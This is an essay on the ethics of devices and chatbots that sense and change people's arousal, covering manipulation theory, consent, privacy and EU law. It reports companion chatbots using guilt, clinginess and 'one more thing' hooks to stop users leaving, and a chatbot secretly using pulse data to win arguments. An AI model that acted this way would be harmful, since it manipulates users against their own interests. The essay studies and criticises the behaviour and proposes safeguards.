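Many people would call it manipulative for a chatbot to read someone's pulse in secret and use it to win an argument. Few would say that of a breathing app, although the app probably does more to the user's body. Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable choice. They disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. Four of their accounts bear on systems that change arousal, and five cases help to tell them apart:

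1. Someone who feels tense opens a breathing app and follows its pacer for five minutes.
2. Before an exam, a school hands out wristbands that tap a slow heartbeat, and tells the students that the wristbands only measure their pulse.
3. A student who has read how the wristband works buys one and wears it to the same exam.
4. A shop plays fast, loud music to get its customers excited, hoping that they will buy more on impulse.
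5. A chatbot uses the user's pulse, without saying so, to choose the tone and argument most likely to change the user's mind.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weak points in how they make them. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting their decision. This covertness explains what seems wrong with the secret heartbeat and the chatbot, because people can't discount or resist an influence they don't know about.

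The main objection is that plenty of manipulation happens in the open. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, borrows the example of a father who keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she visits New York. The guilt trip is obvious, but she still feels guilty and cancels. In another example, a woman who works in online marketing sees more and more ads for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She fully understands the targeting, but the ads still make her wonder whether she should have children.

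Klenk also argues that the hidden-influence view wrongly makes manipulation depend on whether the target notices it rather than on what the influencer does. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, this view implies that the salesman has not manipulated the buyer, even though he did exactly what he would have done to a less alert one. The natural remedy would then be to teach buyers to notice such tactics rather than to restrict salesmen's use of them.

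People who recognize a guilt trip and give in anyway seem, in some cases, to have made their own choice, perhaps for a bad reason. This argument is weaker for arousal, because knowing that a shop's music is meant to excite you won't necessarily keep your pulse down.

The definition also covers only influence on decisions. A student who feels calmer before an exam may not have decided anything differently, so on a strict reading the secret heartbeat might not count.

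### Bypassing reason

Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of subliminal advertising as people usually imagine it, where an unnoticed message makes someone buy a drink. A wearable device that taps slowly on the wrist may be closer to this than most real advertising, because the tapping gives the wearer nothing to think about.

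The word "bypass" is hard to interpret. Read strictly, it covers hardly anything, since people go on thinking while others nag them or make them feel guilty. A politician who fakes piety to win religious voters even depends on their reasoning, because they have to infer that he is one of them. Read loosely, it covers any non-rational influence, including a graphic warning about smoking or a smart suit at a job interview.

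Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation interferes with reasoning instead of bypassing it. The encyclopedia describes Massimo Renzo's version, in which the manipulator exploits people's ability to respond to reasons so that they do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. This account fits the politician example well, but someone still has to decide which reasons count. A student may have a reason to be calm, because panic could lower her marks, and a reason to be nervous, because she hasn't revised.

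### Leading emotions astray

*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares a manipulator to someone adjusting a machine with three levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has an ideal setting. People should attend to beliefs that are true and relevant, and they should most want to do what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move one of these levers away from its ideal setting.

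This account is the most relevant to arousal. In one of Noggle's examples, Jill is worried that her employer will lay people off. While she and her partner Jack are discussing whose family to visit for the holidays, he reminds her of the lay-offs so that she will be too anxious to stand up to him. Her fear may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the decision Jack is using it to influence. A shop that excites its customers before they look at the price does something similar.

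The ideal is whatever the influencer believes it to be. Noggle compares this to lying, which depends on what the speaker believes and not on what is true. An influencer who tries to move someone's emotions toward what the influencer sincerely considers ideal is therefore not manipulating them, even without using arguments. Noggle calls this "non-rational counselling" and counts some behaviour therapy as an example.

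One objection to Noggle's account is that it implies a racist who sincerely believes that people ought to fear some group does not manipulate them by trying to frighten them. Noggle accepts this and replies that such behaviour can be wrong in other ways, and even worse than manipulation. But the account would also exclude many uses of calming devices, because their makers usually do believe that users would be better off calmer. Even an employer who secretly calmed the whole staff out of real concern would not count as manipulating their emotions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Noggle's approach as the most influential account of manipulation, but rejects it.

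Arousal also need not be about anything. *Wired Emotions* (Steinert and Friedrich, 2019) distinguishes emotions, such as anger at someone, from moods, which are more diffuse and have no particular object. Without an object, it is hard to say whether such a state is a fitting response. Noggle's point about attention still applies, since calm and agitated people notice different things.

### Careless influence

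Klenk's own account shifts the focus from whether the person goes wrong to whether the influencer cares about the person's reasons. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if two things are true:

- they use some method to get another person to do, think or feel something; and
- they disregard whether that method shows the other person any reasons there may be for it.

A parent who tricks a small child into going to bed meets both conditions for manipulation, even though the child has good reason to sleep. Klenk treats "manipulation" as a neutral term and suspects that this kind of manipulation is often permissible.

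In practice, a method is manipulative if the designer would have chosen it even if it had not shown users any reasons. Klenk applies this test to notifications from the meditation app Headspace. They are not manipulative if the company sends them because they remind users why mindfulness is worth the time, but they are manipulative if it would send them even without that reminder, to get people to open the app more often.

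Critics can object that this covers far too much, including a large share of ordinary selling. Klenk answers that an influence can be manipulative without being wrong, all things considered. That reply is fair, but the account is then little help in telling good devices from bad ones. A slow heartbeat can't reveal a reason for anything, so the maker of a calming wristband would count as manipulating every wearer, unless we say informed wearers are using it to influence themselves.

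In 2021, Klenk also suggested that machines might be unable to influence people in any other way, because most AI systems could not understand causes, let alone reasons. Language models can now explain reasons well, so it matters more whether developers reward them for doing so.

### Where the accounts disagree

None of these philosophers wrote about the five cases, so the verdicts below come from applying their definitions.

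| Case | Hidden influence | Bypassing reason | Noggle | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing app | No | No | No | No, unless the maker cares only about use |
| Secret heartbeat | Yes, if it affects a decision | Yes | The lie is, the calming isn't | Yes |
| Chosen heartbeat | No | Unclear | No | Only if the maker is the influencer |
| Shop | Only if customers don't notice | Only on the loose reading | Yes, unless the shop thinks the excitement fits | Yes |
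| Chatbot | Yes | Partly, since it also gives arguments | Only if it is meant to mislead | Yes, if it would use whatever works |

The secret and chosen heartbeats involve the same vibration on the same wrist, so the mechanism alone can't distinguish them. They differ in what the wearer knows and has chosen, which favours the hidden-influence account. On Noggle's account, a school may secretly calm students it sincerely thinks are too nervous, but may not lie about what the wristband does.

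The shop example counts against the hidden-influence account of manipulation. If the shop put up a sign explaining that it plays music to excite customers, the influence would no longer be hidden, but some customers would probably still buy a coat they didn't want.

The chatbot is the hardest case because its arguments may be good. In the persuasion experiment described earlier, it argued against whatever each participant believed, so whether its makers agreed with it was hardly relevant. Noggle's account requires an intention to lead people astray, and the makers may have been indifferent to what participants ended up believing. Klenk's account covers indifference. It also suits systems that learn from a reward, because such a system repeats what worked and has no standard for what the user ought to feel. For these systems, Klenk's seems the most useful of the four accounts for spotting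 possible manipulation, though deciding whether the manipulation is wrong requires further argument.

### The case for mindless computing

In 2015 Adams and colleagues proposed "mindless computing", technology that influences people without relying on their attention or effort. One argument for it is that people have the least attention to spare when they most need help. Another is that surroundings affect people's mood whether or not anyone designs them to. An exam hall has to have some lighting and some level of noise, so its designers may as well choose lighting and noise levels that calm people.

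There is also a moral case for these systems. Cowie, in *Ethical issues in affective computing*, points out that technology for making people feel better directly serves what utilitarians regard as the basic moral duty, increasing happiness. Critics who give good feelings no moral value will see only the drawbacks. Sparing a student an hour of dread with a wristband is a real benefit, and anyone who objects on grounds of autonomy should have to show that the objection outweighs it.

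The argument from surroundings is the weaker of the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar defence of nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices. A man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't excuse deliberately bumping a rival for the job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, an exam hall needs lighting, but that alone doesn't justify lighting that tracks each student's pulse and keeps adjusting until the pulse falls. The man harms his rival, whereas the lighting may help the student, so the analogy shows that a deliberate influence needs its own justification, but not that it can't have one.

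The argument from attention is better, but it only supports having the device work without the student's attention during the exam. It doesn't support secrecy, because the school could explain the wristband a week earlier. Secrecy would be needed only if the device stopped working once people understood it, and the heartbeat experiments have not settled whether it would.

### Machines with an agenda

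A closed loop needs a target state that somebody has to choose, so Fairclough describes such a system as a machine with an agenda. Ordinary software acts on the user's instructions, but once the user chooses to start a closed-loop system, it determines when and how to act, which means the user gives up some control.

A lot then depends on whose goals the target serves. Fairclough notes that the user's manager, colleagues and family may have a stake in it, as may the designer and the company that supplied the technology. A loop meant to raise productivity, for example, "could enfranchise the board of directors whilst enslaving their employees". Goals that the user shares can also lead to harm, as when a game keeps its player so engaged that they lose a night's sleep.

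Fairclough's safeguards include matching the system's responses to the user's goals and values and letting the user turn the adaptation off at any time. But serving the user's own goal may not be enough if the user can't notice the influence. Suppose someone sets her earphones to keep her calm at work, and they do it by changing her music too slightly for her to notice. On Monday they calm her before a presentation, as she wanted. On Tuesday her manager offers her a worse contract, her pulse rises, and the earphones calm her again. She might sign something she would otherwise have refused. The goal was hers on both days, but on Tuesday she would have wanted an exception, and she had no way of knowing that she should make one or turn the adaptation off.

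The problem can't only be that she didn't notice, though. Klenk points out that a nurse isn't manipulating a patient under anaesthetic, who doesn't notice what the nurse is doing. Most people don't object to pacemakers either. Tuesday was different because the earphones changed her state while she was making a decision.

Farina's *From knowing too little to knowing too much* argues that changing people's emotions can interfere with their autonomy. Autonomous people can check whether what they are about to do fits their values, and emotions help them do it. On one theory that Farina discusses, a moral judgment simply is a feeling, and reasoning supplies the justification afterwards. On a more modest theory, emotions make people's values more noticeable to them. Either way, changing the emotion interferes with the check. The modest theory is enough for the argument, and the stronger one is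 much less plausible as an account of every decision. Farina also allows that influencing emotions can be good for people, for instance when someone wants help controlling an emotion that has led to dangerous behaviour.

So when a loop helps someone fall asleep, serving the user's own goal is probably enough, since no decision is at stake and the sleeper can judge the result in the morning, but it isn't enough during a negotiation. A record of what the loop did and when would at least let the woman with the earphones see what had happened on Tuesday and change the settings.

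A body sensor can't replace that kind of review. The mathematician Norbert Wiener proposed that a human arbitrator regularly step in while such a system learns, to keep it in line with human values. Fairclough considers whether signals from the user's body could replace the arbitrator, but doubts they are reliable enough. In the contract example they would fail even if perfectly reliable, because the system would count a falling pulse as success.

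### Calming a justified anger or fear

Emotions also help people recognize what needs their attention. In one of Noggle's examples, fear makes us notice an approaching tornado. If a device calms someone who has good reason to be afraid, it may remove a warning along with the discomfort.

More accurate sensors would not solve this. A perfect system could detect that an employee was angry, but determining whether the anger was justified would require other information, such as whether the employer had withheld wages. Good intentions would not solve it either. On Noggle's account, a designer who wrongly believed that the anger was out of place would not be manipulating the employee, but the employee would still lose some of the motivation to complain.

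Steinert and Friedrich, writing about brain–computer interfaces, imagine an apartment whose lighting adjusts automatically to calm an angry resident. We usually hold people partly responsible for their emotions because they can learn to regulate them. It is less clear how responsible they are when the lighting partly regulates their emotions for them. Steinert and Friedrich also discuss military uses, where reducing soldiers' anger might prevent atrocities but reducing their fear, empathy or remorse might make them more aggressive. The same questions arise for any device that can lower arousal automatically.

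Calming people can leave a justified emotion in place. A person can be too angry about a real injustice, and may argue the case better after calming down. In the doppel experiment, the slow beat only limited the rise in people's anxiety. Some emotions conflict with the person's own judgment. Someone who believes flying is safe but is still terrified of it loses nothing important by becoming calmer.

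The risk is greatest when a system calms someone automatically, day after day, in a situation that ought to change. A nurse on an understaffed ward might feel better with calming earphones and also complain less, which would suit the hospital. This is speculation, because none of the trials described so far measured whether calmer people put up with worse conditions. Researchers could test it by making unfair offers to people with and without a calming device and comparing how many refuse. In the meantime, a system could ask its user whether something is wrong before it tries to calm them.

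### Provoking emotion without a sensor

Companies can also profit from raising arousal, even without a body sensor. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied what companion chatbots say when a user tries to leave. They tested six apps 200 times each, with GPT-4o playing a user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it tried to make the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss or ignored the goodbye.

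The share of manipulative replies was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish; across all 1,200 goodbyes, the share was about 31%. Flourish's result suggests that apps can avoid such replies, but one app isn't enough to show that its business model is the reason.

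In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot sent one of six replies, and people could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
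| Neutral goodbye | 16 s | 0.2 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 s | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm (in words) | 63 s | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains about getting no answer | 55 s | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 s | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user | 42 s | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the chat longer. The paper reports increases of up to 14 times, which fits the number of messages. The longest extra time was about six times that of the neutral goodbye, a difference of less than a minute and a half.

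Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In the statistical analysis, curiosity accounted for part of the effect of the "one more thing" reply. Anger accounted for part of the extra messages after all five replies, but not for the extra time, perhaps because people sent a quick retort and left. Participants rated these feelings after the chat had ended, so what happened in between may have affected their memories. But the conversations also suggest that people weren't staying for enjoyment. In a sample of 250 conversations in which people kept writing, about 75% of the people said again that they wanted to leave.

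These numbers show what a system could learn if its reward were engagement. If a bandit, the simple learning method described earlier, earned one point for every message a user sent after saying goodbye, it would learn to use "one more thing", which earns 3.6 points. Without that reply, it would learn to grab the user by the arm, which drew the most negative reactions, rather than give a polite goodbye, which earns 0.2 points. The study doesn't show that any of the apps learned their replies this way. Developers may have asked for clingy characters, or the language models may have learned such lines from fiction.

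Cancellations might lead companies to remove some of these replies. The arm-grabbing and needy replies made people much more likely to say they would quit. But "one more thing" kept people in the conversation longest without that effect, so a company that watched only its cancellations would have no reason to remove it.

Participants rated all five replies as more manipulative than the neutral one, although "Please don't leave" is an open appeal. This is some evidence that the hidden-influence account is narrower than the ordinary meaning of "manipulation". Klenk's account fits the ratings better, since none of the replies gives the user a good reason to stay.

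### What sensing would add

Farina points out that a manipulator benefits from recognizing someone's emotions both before and after trying to change them. A companion app without a sensor can record whether the user stayed, but it gets much less information about how the user felt. If the user says goodbye once a day, the app gets about 30 results a month. If it also read the user's pulse after each of 20 replies a day, it would get 600 pulse readings a month and could identify much sooner what excites or upsets that person.

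A company could also use a sensor to choose when to influence someone. According to a leaked document that Steinert and Friedrich mention, Facebook's algorithms could detect users' emotional states, so that advertisers could reach teenagers when they needed a "confidence boost". Facebook had to rely on what people did online, but a watch could detect stress even if its wearer posted nothing.

More data would not necessarily give a company more power, however. A fast pulse is still ambiguous, and a company that wants people to stay longer can measure how long they stay. The persuasion experiment also did not show whether the chatbot needed correct body data. A sensor would probably be most useful when people's behaviour reveals little about how they feel. In the sample of continued conversations, about 43% of people answered the chatbot politely, even after it had grabbed them by the arm.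 An app that had only the text might conclude that they didn't mind, while one with a sensor might detect that they did. The company could use that information to let them go sooner or to find out how far it could push them.

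## What consent and transparency require

Someone who lets an app read their pulse has not agreed to let its maker test how much it can change their emotional state. Consent to a system that senses and changes arousal covers several separate things, and a single "Accept" button can easily hide the differences between them.

### Four things to agree to

A person can agree to any of these:

- measurement, in which a device records their pulse, voice or movements;
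- inference, in which software turns the recordings into an estimate such as "stressed";
- action, in which the system responds to the estimate;
- the target state, meaning the level of arousal the system tries to produce.

People can reasonably accept one use of these systems and refuse another. A runner may want a heart rate reading but no stress score. Someone else may like the score but not want a meditation to start unprompted. A third person may want help staying calm in an exam but not in a pay negotiation.

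Changing a user's arousal can also affect behavior the user didn't intend to change. *Listen to your heart* (2013) reports experiments in which people who heard a false fast heartbeat volunteered more for a good cause and lied less for their own gain than people who heard a normal one. These changes are welcome, but someone who chose a fast beat to stay awake probably wouldn't expect it to affect their honesty. A maker can tell users about the side effects it knows of, even though it can't list them all.

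A product for call centres shows how these choices can look in practice. Cisco sells software that estimates how burnt out each call-centre worker, or agent, is and offers one-minute breaks. It doesn't use body sensors, but it is still a closed loop. It scores the agent after every call, offers a break if the score crosses a threshold, and then scores the next call. Cisco's setup instructions give the agent no say in any of the four:

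| To agree to | Setting | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Call recording, which must be on | Employer |
| Inference | "Detect agent burnout", for everyone or for chosen agents | Employer's administrator |
| Action | "Send wellness break reminders" | Employer's administrator |
| Target state | No setting for the threshold | Neither employer nor agent |

Separate switches for inference and action are sensible, but they don't protect agents if someone else controls both. An administrator could turn off the breaks and keep the scores, leaving agents monitored with none of the benefit. Cisco recommends telling agents that the feature is on and that it uses AI, but this notice doesn't by itself give them a chance to refuse.

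### Calming clips in call centres

First Horizon, a Memphis bank, tested a more personal version. When the software classified an agent as stressed, it showed them a one-minute video of their own photos set to music, with a breathing guide. When the idea spread on social media in 2024, people called it "bleak" and "grim" (Mitchell, 2024, *First Horizon Bank Receives Backlash for “Bleak” Tactic*).

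The software calculated the stress score without measuring the agent's body. According to TechSpot, it used customers' survey answers, the time they had spent in queues and automated menus, and how often they had called back. A Cisco executive said that agents' language could also reveal stress. Most of these signals describe the customer's experience, so the software largely inferred stress from its likely causes. An agent might stay calm with a furious caller, or be upset about something at home during an easy shift. Cisco also acknowledges that when several agents handle a call, its current software assigns the whole transcript to the primary agent, who could therefore get a stress score based partly on a colleague's words.

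TechSpot reports that burnout fell by 13% in a nine-week test with 30 workers and by 20% in a six-week test with 160 agents and 14 supervisors. It mentions no comparison group, so quieter weeks could explain some of the fall. TechSpot also describes First Horizon, a bank, as using the system, but the bank later said that the initiatives "have not been rolled out" to its contact centre. The bank also said it had never committed to using the product, in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Call Centers Introduce ‘Emotion Canceling’ AI as a ‘Mental Shield’ for Workers*. Both statements are consistent with the bank having tried the system without adopting it.

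Agents would have chosen their own photos and songs, giving them control over the content. But these choices can go out of date, and a montage might show a partner who has since left.

It is less clear whether agents could decline the break itself. In Cisco's instructions, the software offers breaks, but an earlier Cisco press release describes the agent as "automatically set up for a break and served" the video. Thrive Global, which makes the videos, also calls the process automatic. If the video starts by itself, agents need to agree beforehand because they can't ignore it as they could an offer.

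Even an agent who is asked for consent may not feel free to refuse. Davis and Ruotsalo (2024), in *Physiological Data*, use the term "coerced utilization" for social, economic or legal pressure to adopt a technology. Cisco tells employers not to use the burnout scores to appraise, pay or penalize anyone. But its report for supervisors shows each agent's number of breaks beside their workload and performance, and Cisco explains that more breaks indicate higher burnout scores. A supervisor who reads the report will probably notice who is struggling. The report also compares agents who have the feature with those who don't, so someone who opts out may stand out too.

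A special status code gives agents some protection by letting employers keep the breaks from affecting performance figures, though Cisco doesn't intend agents to see the code. Agents would be better protected if they switched the feature on themselves, only they could see their individual scores, and the employer received figures for large groups. The employer could still find out which shifts are hardest and add staff, but a supervisor couldn't help a particular agent until the agent asked.

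### Whether disclosure spoils the effect

Nobody can consent to an action they don't know about, and a false heartbeat may work only on people who don't know that it is false. The experiments described earlier can't settle this, because each of them withheld something:

| Experiment | What participants heard about the vibration | What they didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| EmotionCheck | It was their real heart rate | It was a constant slow beat |
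| doppel | The device measured blood pressure and might vibrate | The vibration was meant to calm them |
| BoostMeUp | It might or might not match their heart rate | Whether it was slower or faster |
| Zhao and colleagues | It helped the watch collect data and might or might not match their heart rate | It was meant to reduce craving |
| Kim and colleagues | It matched their real heartbeat | In one block it was someone else's |

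Researchers such as Azevedo and colleagues hid the purpose of their devices from participants to keep expectations from affecting the results. That reason doesn't apply to a product, because users lose nothing if expecting to feel calmer helps them feel calmer. Hiding the purpose in a study also doesn't show that the devices need secrecy to work. Little is hidden from users of the commercial doppel, who measure their resting pulse with an app and choose the speed of the beat themselves.

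*Mindless Computing* describes a plate that uses an illusion to change how large a portion looks. Visual illusions usually persist after people learn about them, so the plate might well work on someone who knows about the illusion. A slow beat might also keep working after disclosure if the body responds to its rhythm. If it works because people mistake it for their own heartbeat, telling them that it isn't could weaken the effect, but they could still be told that it is meant to calm them.

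Research on open-label placebos gives some hope that an intervention can still work when people know what it is. Patients in these trials take a pill they know is inert, usually after hearing why it might help anyway, and some trials have found that symptoms such as those of irritable bowel syndrome still improve. But a false heartbeat is only loosely comparable, because it may work only if users mistake it for their own, while a patient can expect a pill to help without believing anything false about it.

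The closest evidence on open use of a wristband comes from Bartlett, Frings and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Doppel’s impact on Anxiety and Focus amongst adults with ADHD*. They gave 49 young adults with ADHD a doppel wristband to use for eight weeks. The app offered rhythms named "relax", "calm" and "focus", so users knew what the vibrations were for. The real device vibrated at 75% to 95% of the user's resting pulse. The comparison device had the same three settings but vibrated only between once a minute and once every five minutes. Neither the users nor the researchers knew who had which device.

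| Average anxiety (scale of 20 to 80) | Start | Four weeks | Eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real rhythm | 55.3 | 47.0 | 42.3 |
| Comparison | 57.1 | 44.2 | 43.7 |

Anxiety fell by about 13 points in both groups, with no significant difference between them. Knowing the purpose evidently didn't prevent improvement. But the trial had no group without a device, so the fall could have come from expecting to feel better, from the passage of time, or from people having joined when they were unusually anxious. The trial also doesn't rule out a benefit from the slow rhythm, because only 32 people finished. A rough calculation from their final scores gives a range from about 10 points in favour of the real rhythm to 7 points against it, which includes the six-point benefit in the earlier speech experiment.

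People who know what a device is for may also report the result they think the researchers want. *False physiological feedback and emotion* (Beck, Elliott and colleagues, 1988) tested whether this could explain Valins's false-heartbeat results. Two of its four experiments used 17 combinations of instructions, pictures and feedback. The usual effect appeared under many of them, so it may depend less on beliefs about the heart than Valins thought. An open trial of a calming wristband would therefore need a comparison device with an equally convincing explanation, as well as measures other than self-report.

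A company could take a middle course between secrecy and full disclosure by explaining that the wristband is meant to calm people and sometimes uses a false beat, then asking whether the buyer is willing not to know when. BoostMeUp's wording is close to this. The buyer would agree to limited uncertainty and could end it by checking a record later. If even this much disclosure stopped the device from working, its maker would have to give up the effect, because selling it would require deceiving every customer for as long as they wore it. Researchers who use deception have an ethics committee's approval and a date on which they tell participants the truth, but a product has no such date unless someone sets one.

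### Consent in a loop that acts all day

A system could ask permission every time it acts. The detector in the earlier example, which takes a reading every three minutes, would raise 29 correct alarms and 23 false ones in a 16-hour day, so the user would get a request about every 18 minutes. Most people would soon tap "yes" without reading, and the requests might themselves be stressful. A single agreement on the first day would avoid the interruptions but would have to cover about 19,000 actions a year.

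Advance instructions are a reasonable compromise. While calm, a user could set an earphone to start a breathing exercise if their pulse stays high for ten minutes at their desk, but never during a meeting with their manager. Such instructions work only if the device can recognize the situation. It can check a clock or a calendar, but it can't follow an instruction not to calm the user when they are right to be angry, because it can't judge whether the anger is justified.

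A distressed user may also refuse something they asked for earlier. The case for following the earlier instruction is strongest in addiction. Zhao and colleagues suggest using the slow beat to prevent relapse, and someone who craves a drink might switch off the device they chose for that moment. Still, on present evidence, the device should stop when the user refuses. If stopping is a mistake, the user misses one session of uncertain benefit, whereas a device that ignores a refusal could make a distressed person feel trapped. The answer might be different for a treatment with a large, proven benefit.

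Limits that the user can see beforehand reduce the harm from mistakes. Cisco's software recommends at most one break every 90 minutes and three per shift. The 90-minute rule alone would allow up to six in an eight-hour shift, so the per-shift limit halves the maximum. Neither limit improves the timing, since all three breaks could come when the agent is calm.

A stop control has to work for someone who is too upset to search through menus. A button on the device is better than a setting in an app, and both are better than Cisco's arrangement, which puts the switch for the breaks in the administrator's control panel. It should also be clear whether "stop" ends the sound, the scoring or the recording, or deletes what the system has learned. When an administrator removes an agent from Cisco's feature, the company deletes that agent's trained model during the next off-hours. But a stop control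 doesn't help people who don't notice that the system is acting, like the woman with the earphones in the earlier example.

Consent also needs renewing, because the system changes. Cisco retrains each agent's model every 15 days, using the previous 30 days of data. It makes more sense to ask again when there is a new signal, inference, type of action, target or recipient of the data than after every retraining. Asking would achieve little if the software still used the same signals for the same purpose. If a year passes without such a change, the user could get a reminder with a record, for example that the system acted 41 times last month and the user stopped it 12 times. It would be best to ask after a few days without the device, so that the user can compare.

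### Three safeguards for chatbots

Wei and colleagues found that their chatbot was rated more persuasive when it secretly received body data. They propose a persistent indicator, a mode without sensing, and an audit trail.

The indicator would show when the chatbot has access to body data and when it uses them to adapt its replies. Wei and colleagues want it to describe the flow of data rather than guess at the user's state, with more detail on request. For example, it could say "Heart rate sent with your last message" instead of "You seem tense", which may be wrong. In the second half of their experiment, an indicator would have shown participants which of the two conversations used their data.

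A light that comes on whenever software sends a user's data to a language model would not show what difference the data made. Software can easily detect that it sent the data, but not whether the model used them. In Wei and colleagues' preliminary test, data had no visible effect without an instruction to use them, so such a light would have overstated their influence. Users may also stop noticing a light that is always on.

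The mode without sensing would let people turn off the adaptation and keep the rest of the service. Wei and colleagues specify that this mode must remove both the body data and the instructions for acting on them, and that users must be able to reach the control throughout the conversation. If the instructions remained, the chatbot could try to infer the user's state from words alone. Users could compare the two modes, though a few conversations on different topics wouldn't tell them much. Turning off the sensor also wouldn't stop other emotional pressure, such as the guilt that companion apps have used to delay goodbyes.

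The audit trail would record which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions for adapting were active. An independent evaluator could use it to check that the "off" setting worked. The audit trail alone wouldn't show why the chatbot chose a particular argument, but it could support a test of whether the body data affected the replies. With the full prompt and the same version of the model, the evaluator could generate many replies with the data and many without, and compare them. Wei and colleagues did something similar in their preliminary test.

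These records cover a system's measurements and actions more fully than its target. In Wei and colleagues' chatbot, the prompt stated the goal by telling the model to argue the opposite side. A system that learns from a reward may learn to keep users talking without any written instruction to do so, so its audit trail should also record the reward.

### Children and patients

When a system infers a child's emotional state, it matters a great deal who is told. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology* reports a pilot trial of the Anxiety Meter, a wearable that makes autistic children aware of signs of their anxiety. Children who used it were more likely than those in the control group to start calming themselves during stressful laboratory tasks, and their heart rates rose less. *A Review of Wearable Solutions for Physiological and Emotional Monitoring* describes another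 wearable, then in development, that used technology also called the Anxiety Meter to notify a caregiver when the wearer's anxiety began to rise.

Both devices may measure and infer much the same things, but the first leaves the next step to the child, while the second alerts an adult. The alert could be very valuable for a child who can't easily ask for help, but a teenager might reasonably object to a parent learning about every bout of nerves. A parent's agreement doesn't settle that objection, so the designer should also ask the child, in terms the child understands, about who gets the alerts, and let the child take the device off.

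Patients may agree to a device because they are desperate, or because they fear that refusing will annoy their doctor, so they depend heavily on what the doctor tells them about the evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest their slow vibration as a "digital prescription" for people with alcohol use disorder, but they excluded people with more severe drinking problems, and people in treatment, to avoid harming them. A doctor who prescribed it today would have to tell patients that it has not been shown to help people like them. It would be much worse to repeat the experiment's cover story and say the device is a sensor, because the patient would then receive a treatment without having agreed to it.

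### What body data reveal beyond emotion

Users who agree to have their arousal measured can reveal much more than arousal. Davis and Ruotsalo cite research in which heart rate and movement data helped detect depression, bipolar disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and Parkinson's disease. Researchers have also used brain waves and skin conductance to test whether people recognize information they are trying to conceal. These studies do not show that an ordinary watch can diagnose its wearer. Detecting a condition in a study is much easier than finding it among millions of mostly healthy users, where even a fairly accurate detector raises many false alarms. But a wrong inference can also do harm, for instance if an insurer believes it.

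Davis and Ruotsalo point out that a model can threaten privacy even if it isn't right most of the time, as long as it can identify the few cases in which it is confident. Suppose a watch takes 320 readings a day and a model can interpret only 1% of them with confidence. That is still about three revealing readings a day, or more than 1,000 a year.

Davis and Ruotsalo distinguish three ways of using the data. Applied to an earphone that calms its wearer, they might look like this:

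| Use | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The original purpose | Starting a meditation when the pulse stays high |
| Secondary | A new purpose, with the same data | Estimating the wearer's risk of a heart attack |
| Auxiliary | A new purpose, with other data added | Matching the pulse to a calendar to find which colleague upsets the wearer |

Secondary use is sometimes welcome. A company that finds signs of a serious heart problem has a strong reason to warn the wearer, even though the wearer only asked for meditations. It could avoid much of the dilemma by asking at the start whether the wearer wants such warnings. Davis and Ruotsalo consider auxiliary use the riskiest. They imagine a news site that uses readers' body signals to recommend a healthier mix of articles. The same signals would reveal the readers' private opinions to the site. Readers who hide an opinion by not clicking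 "like" can't easily stop their pulse from changing as they read.

Consent to future uses is especially weak because nobody yet knows everything researchers will be able to infer from today's recordings. Deleting the raw data early therefore protects users better than a long list of permitted uses. A loop needs only the last few minutes of pulse data and a baseline to decide whether to act. A device that processes them itself, as the 2026 smart ring can, doesn't have to send the recording anywhere.

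Deleting sensor data conflicts with keeping an audit trail, since an evaluator can't replay a conversation without the data that shaped it. One compromise is to keep a permanent log of when the system sensed and acted, without the readings, and to store the full data briefly on the user's own device. A user who suspected manipulation could then release the data for that conversation, and the device would delete the rest.

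## What the law requires and who checks

EU law makes some of these safeguards compulsory, but it regulates reading people's emotions much more closely than changing them. The main law, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, places duties on providers, who develop a system and market it under their own name, and on deployers, who use one under their own authority, as an employer might. The US has no equivalent law, and the rules there depend largely on what a device's maker claims and which state the user lives in.

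### What counts as emotion recognition

The AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. A pulse counts as biometric data even if nobody uses it to identify the wearer. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a smartwatch that uses signals such as heart rate to monitor whether its owner is sad, happy or bored, and suggests ways to feel better. The Commission considers it irrelevant whether anyone but the owner sees the results.

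The definition does not cover written text, according to *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II*, a summary by the law firm CMS. It would therefore probably exclude Cisco's burnout score, which comes from transcripts and customer data, but it would include software that judged the same agents by their tone of voice. It also excludes companion chatbots that read only text.

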